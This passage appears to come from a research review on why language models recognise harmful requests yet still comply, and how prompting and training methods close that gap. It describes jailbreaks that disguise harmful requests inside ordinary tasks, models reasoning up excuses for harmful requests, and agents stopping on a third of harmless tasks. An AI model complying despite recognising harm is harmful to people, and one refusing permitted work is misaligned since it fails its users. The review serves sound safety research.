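A probe, a multiple-choice answer and a remark within a response could all count as recognition, but they may measure different things. A probe detects information inside the model, even if that information has no effect on its behaviour. A multiple-choice answer depends on whether the model can use the information when asked, and on how it handles the format. A remark depends on whether the model brings up the harm unprompted. A probe could therefore find recognition in a model that answers the multiple-choice question incorrectly and does not mention the harm in its response.

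A model's remarks are particularly uncertain evidence of whether it noticed a danger, because the judge assessing them can also make errors. For openly harmful requests, the judge in *Compositional Unalignment* had no written description of the danger, so it had to identify the danger itself before deciding whether the model had noticed it.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, changing the internal harm signal changed whether the model said a request was harmful. That shouldn't happen if the signal reflected only alarming words that the model otherwise ignored. The reasoning models in Yong and Bach's study labelled requests unsafe when asked and often called them harmful without being asked. The objection that a probe may detect only alarming words is therefore more serious for claims that rest on a probe alone than for studies that also ask the model about the same request.

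A model's recognition of harm can also change before it acts. The harm signal in s1.1-7B weakened during its reasoning, and the office agents often missed a danger at the final click that they identified when they saw all the pages together. Yong and Bach come closest to comparing all the measures on one model, but they don't report whether the measures agree on each request.

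## Can training or prompting bring the two measures into line?

Training can bring the results of the direct and indirect tests much closer together, at least on harmful requests like those used in training. Prompting a model to consider safety before it answers can prevent many harmful answers, but the two tests sometimes still disagree on almost as many requests as before.

A model that refuses harmful requests but can't pick out unsafe prompts when asked needs a different remedy from one that recognises harm and helps anyway. A method that improves one result may not improve the other, so researchers have to run both tests before and after applying it, but most repeat only the test of how the model responds.

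### Training on contrasting answers

Wang and colleagues tried to improve models that refused well but chose badly between answers. They took more than 900 questions from Do-Not-Answer, a public set of harmful questions, and turned them into training material in four steps:

1. A well-behaved model, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote a safe answer to each question.
2. A jailbroken model wrote an unsafe answer as a contrast.
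3. A stronger model, such as GPT-4, checked the answers, and people rewrote any that weren't clearly safe or unsafe.
4. The team combined each question with its two answers and trained the model to choose the safe one.

The team trained five open models (ChatGLM2-6B, two sizes of InternLM and two of Qwen) on two passes through this material, then tested them on its 75 questions, none of which were in the training set. Most models scored about 80% or more on the Consistent Safety Score, the share of questions passed in both forms. ChatGLM2's score rose by 69.33 percentage points, or 52 questions.

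Wang and colleagues give only this combined score after training, but it is enough to show that ChatGLM2's two results agreed much more often than before. Before training, the model passed 64 of the 75 questions in open-ended form and 13 in multiple-choice form, so its results could match on at most 24. It must have passed at least 2 questions in both forms. After training, it passed 52 more in both, so its results matched on at least 54.

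It is less clear that ChatGLM2 learned to recognise harm. The training questions had the same format as the test questions, and the team produced the answers to both in the same way. In all five examples Wang and colleagues print from the test, the safe answer begins with "I'm sorry", while most of the unsafe ones begin with something like "Sure" or "Of course". A model could do well on the test by learning to pick the apology, which wouldn't help it pick unsafe prompts out of a list.

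Practice with the format probably explains part of the gain, since a few worked examples had already more than doubled ChatGLM2's multiple-choice score. To find out how much, the team could have trained a second copy of each model on two-option science questions and checked whether its safety score also rose. They could also have added harmless requests for which the apology was the wrong choice. They evaluated the trained models only on their own safety test, so it is unknown how much the training increased refusals of harmless requests.

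### Telling a model to judge the request first

Many models have the opposite problem, particularly with jailbreaks. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, gave five open models 500 prompts that hid a harmful request inside an ordinary task, such as filling in a table. Each model answered the prompts and, separately, judged whether they were harmful. The results, in percent, were:

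| Model | Identified as harmful | Answered safely | Identified as harmful but answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 53 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92 | 35 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 | 8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 21 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99 | 37 | 62.6 |

The proposed remedy, SAGE, is an instruction placed before every request. It tells the model to look for harmful content, break nested tasks into parts, and refuse if it finds any. The model doesn't have to write out its analysis. GPT-4o rated the answers to seven kinds of jailbreak on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. SAGE reduced the average rating from 4.01 to 1.28 for Gemma, from 3.68 to 1.08 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3.20 to 1.06 for Llama-3.1-8B.

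Ding and colleagues also report that SAGE stopped 99% of attacks, but they counted an attack as stopped if the response contained a phrase from a list of refusal phrases. SAGE's prompt includes an instruction to begin refusals with "I cannot", which is on that list, so GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence.

Asking for a judgement accounted for only part of the improvement. On two of the jailbreaks, Gemma's average rating was 4.45 with no defence. It fell to 2.05 when the instruction asked for the analysis but didn't say what to do with the result, and to 1 when the rule for refusing was added.

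SAGE's drawbacks seem modest. Qwen2.5-7B scored 93% on maths problems with and without SAGE, and ratings of its answers to ordinary requests fell from 4.58 to 4.39 out of 5 with it. But these benchmarks aren't designed to detect refusals of requests that only look harmful. The open models took about 4 to 7 seconds per request with SAGE, but we can't tell how much of that SAGE added because no time is given for the models without it.

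Ding and colleagues ran both tests before adding SAGE but only the indirect one afterwards, so their results don't show whether SAGE changed how well the models recognise harm. Llama-3.1-8B identified 67% of the disguised requests as harmful in the direct test before SAGE was added, and refused 98% of a smaller sample afterwards. If its recognition hadn't changed, it would be refusing almost a third of the requests without recognising the harm, but SAGE's detailed instructions may well have improved its recognition too.

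*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used one extra sentence to ask four small reasoning models to determine whether a request was harmful before responding. Average compliance with harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 54.6% in one model and from 72.6% to 37.2% in another. The models had earlier distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as well as ordinary chat models did, so they could probably have identified many of the harmful requests they still helped with. The effect on maths and coding was mixed, and the largest changes were on a contest with only 30 problems.

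### Strengthening the effect of a reminder

Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guard*, looked in the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised unsafe requests. They added a reminder to be responsible before and after each request, and measured how this changed the model's activations on harmful requests. They then steered the activations further in the same direction. On HarmBench, Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 38.0% to 6.8% with the reminder, and to 3.0% when steering was added. Its score on XSTest, which penalises over-refusal, rose from 0.871 to 0.931 with the reminder, then fell to 0.910 when steering was added.

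Zheng and colleagues report that the reminder made the model aware of nearly every risk but didn't always make it refuse, and that steering narrowed this gap. They measured both recognition and refusal with and without steering, but they counted the model as aware if its reasoning contained a word such as "harmful" or "misleading", and both words are in the reminder. In their example, the model writes that it mustn't spread "harmful or misleading info" and then writes an advertisement for an essential oil as a treatment for depression. It may only have been repeating its instructions. The fall in unsafe answers is therefore much better established than the gap between awareness and refusal.

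### Training a model on its own judgements

*SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a model's ability to recognise harm to train how it answers. The model writes eight answers to each request, then judges the request and the answers itself. When it considers the request harmful, a safe answer scores 1 and a harmful one −1. When it considers the request safe, a safe answer scores 0.5 and a harmful one −0.5. A safe answer that doesn't suit the request loses the same number of points instead of earning them, which discourages the model from refusing everything. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

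This study did run both tests before and after, and it reports how often they disagreed on the same request. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on four kinds of jailbreak, in percent. (The first two columns follow from the published rates of harmful answers and disagreements.)

| Method | Identified as harmful | Answered safely | Tests disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 19 | 68 |
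| Reminder to be responsible | 70 | 59 | 31 |
| Example of a refusal in the prompt | 64 | 71 | 41 |
| Training on safe answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| SDGO | 99 | 100 | 1 |

With an example refusal in the prompt, the model's two scores were only 7 points apart, yet the tests disagreed on 41% of requests. If their results had been unrelated, the tests would have disagreed on about 44%. The prompt brought the average scores closer together without making the model refuse the particular requests it recognised as unsafe.

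The reminder had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful answers fell from 34% to 11%, but disagreements fell only from 36% to 29%, because the model refused more requests it hadn't identified as harmful (up from 15% to 27%).

On Qwen, both kinds of training did far better than the prompts. Since ordinary training on safe answers removed most of the disagreement, rewarding the model for consistency may not be essential. SDGO's training used the same four kinds of jailbreak as this comparison, although Ding and colleagues report that it also worked on kinds left out of training.

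SDGO raised Qwen's recognition from 75% to 99%, even though it rewarded the model for its answers. The model may have got better at finding the harmful request inside a jailbreak, or it may have started calling anything that resembled a jailbreak harmful. The comparison contains only harmful requests, so it can't show which happened. Ding and colleagues included harmless requests in the training to prevent over-refusal, and the model's scores on maths, general knowledge and following instructions hardly changed. But a fair test of recognition would also need harmless requests in the same disguises.

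Some evidence suggests that SDGO linked the two abilities. When the team gave the trained model a few more examples of how to label harmful requests, its answers also became safer. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues trained models on open-ended answers alone, the models gave better answers but became little or no better at choosing between options.

### Training a model to reason over a written policy

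A model can also learn the rules that should connect its judgement to its answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series reasoning models. It first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt and had a model reason about the policy before answering. OpenAI removed the policy from these examples and trained on the rest, so that the new model had to recall the rules. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the policy.

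OpenAI reports that the resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o at refusing jailbroken requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. This is good evidence that o1 didn't simply refuse more often. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in other ways, and OpenAI judged only the answers. In OpenAI's published example, o1 does identify the harm in its reasoning before refusing, but one example can't show how often that happens.

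Later researchers used much less training. STAR-1 is a dataset of 1,000 examples of reasoning based on AI companies' usage policies. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on it as a comparison for their own method, the model's unsafe answers on HarmBench fell from 38.0% to 1.3%. The model's XSTest score rose slightly, from 0.871 to 0.896, but its score on a hard test of academic knowledge fell from 75.6% to 70.8%. In the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the XSTest score also fell slightly.

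Yong and Bach added only 50 of these examples to the 1,000 science and maths examples used to train s1.1-7B, one of the models that had labelled nearly all harmful requests unsafe but answered most of them. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned about as well as before. The labelling results come from the original models, and the main evaluation of the retrained model covers only its answers and reasoning ability. If it still labelled at least 95% of harmful requests unsafe, the two tests would agree on at least 90% of them.

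Even after the training, about 37% of the model's safe responses contained an excuse for the harmful request in their reasoning, such as a suggestion that the user might be a researcher. Yong and Bach found that the model had become less inclined to comply, so it refused despite the excuse. This suggests that training can make a model's answers safe without removing the reasoning that used to lead to unsafe ones.

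In and colleagues then trained models to judge harm without being asked. Each of their 1,000 training examples has three steps: understand the request, say in one sentence whether it is harmful, then either solve the problem or stop. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 90 minutes on one graphics card, and the extra sentence should add little computation to each answer. They report less harmful behaviour and less over-refusal than with earlier training methods. Again, they ran their direct test on models that hadn't had this training.

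Training can change how often a model identifies harm when asked directly. SDGO changed this rate by 24 points for Qwen, so researchers still need to repeat the direct test after training. The information inside a model may be stable even when its answers change. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), three models complied with most harmful requests after training on 300 harmful examples, but probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly inside them.

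OpenAI has since changed what it trains models to do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares training for refusal, used for o3, with training for safe answers, used for GPT-5 Thinking. A model trained the second way might correctly classify a request as harmful and still respond with safe, useful information. An evaluator who counted only outright refusals as safe would mistake this for a disagreement between the two measures.

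Reasoning before acting makes agents safer even without new safety training, but not safe enough. With reasoning on, open-weight and flagship models took the harmful action in 18% to 52% of runs in the office tasks from Zhou and colleagues. They finished at least 92% of the harmless tasks, so they weren't just refusing to work. Claude Opus 5 caused harm far less often, but it also stopped on 24% to 33% of the harmless tasks.
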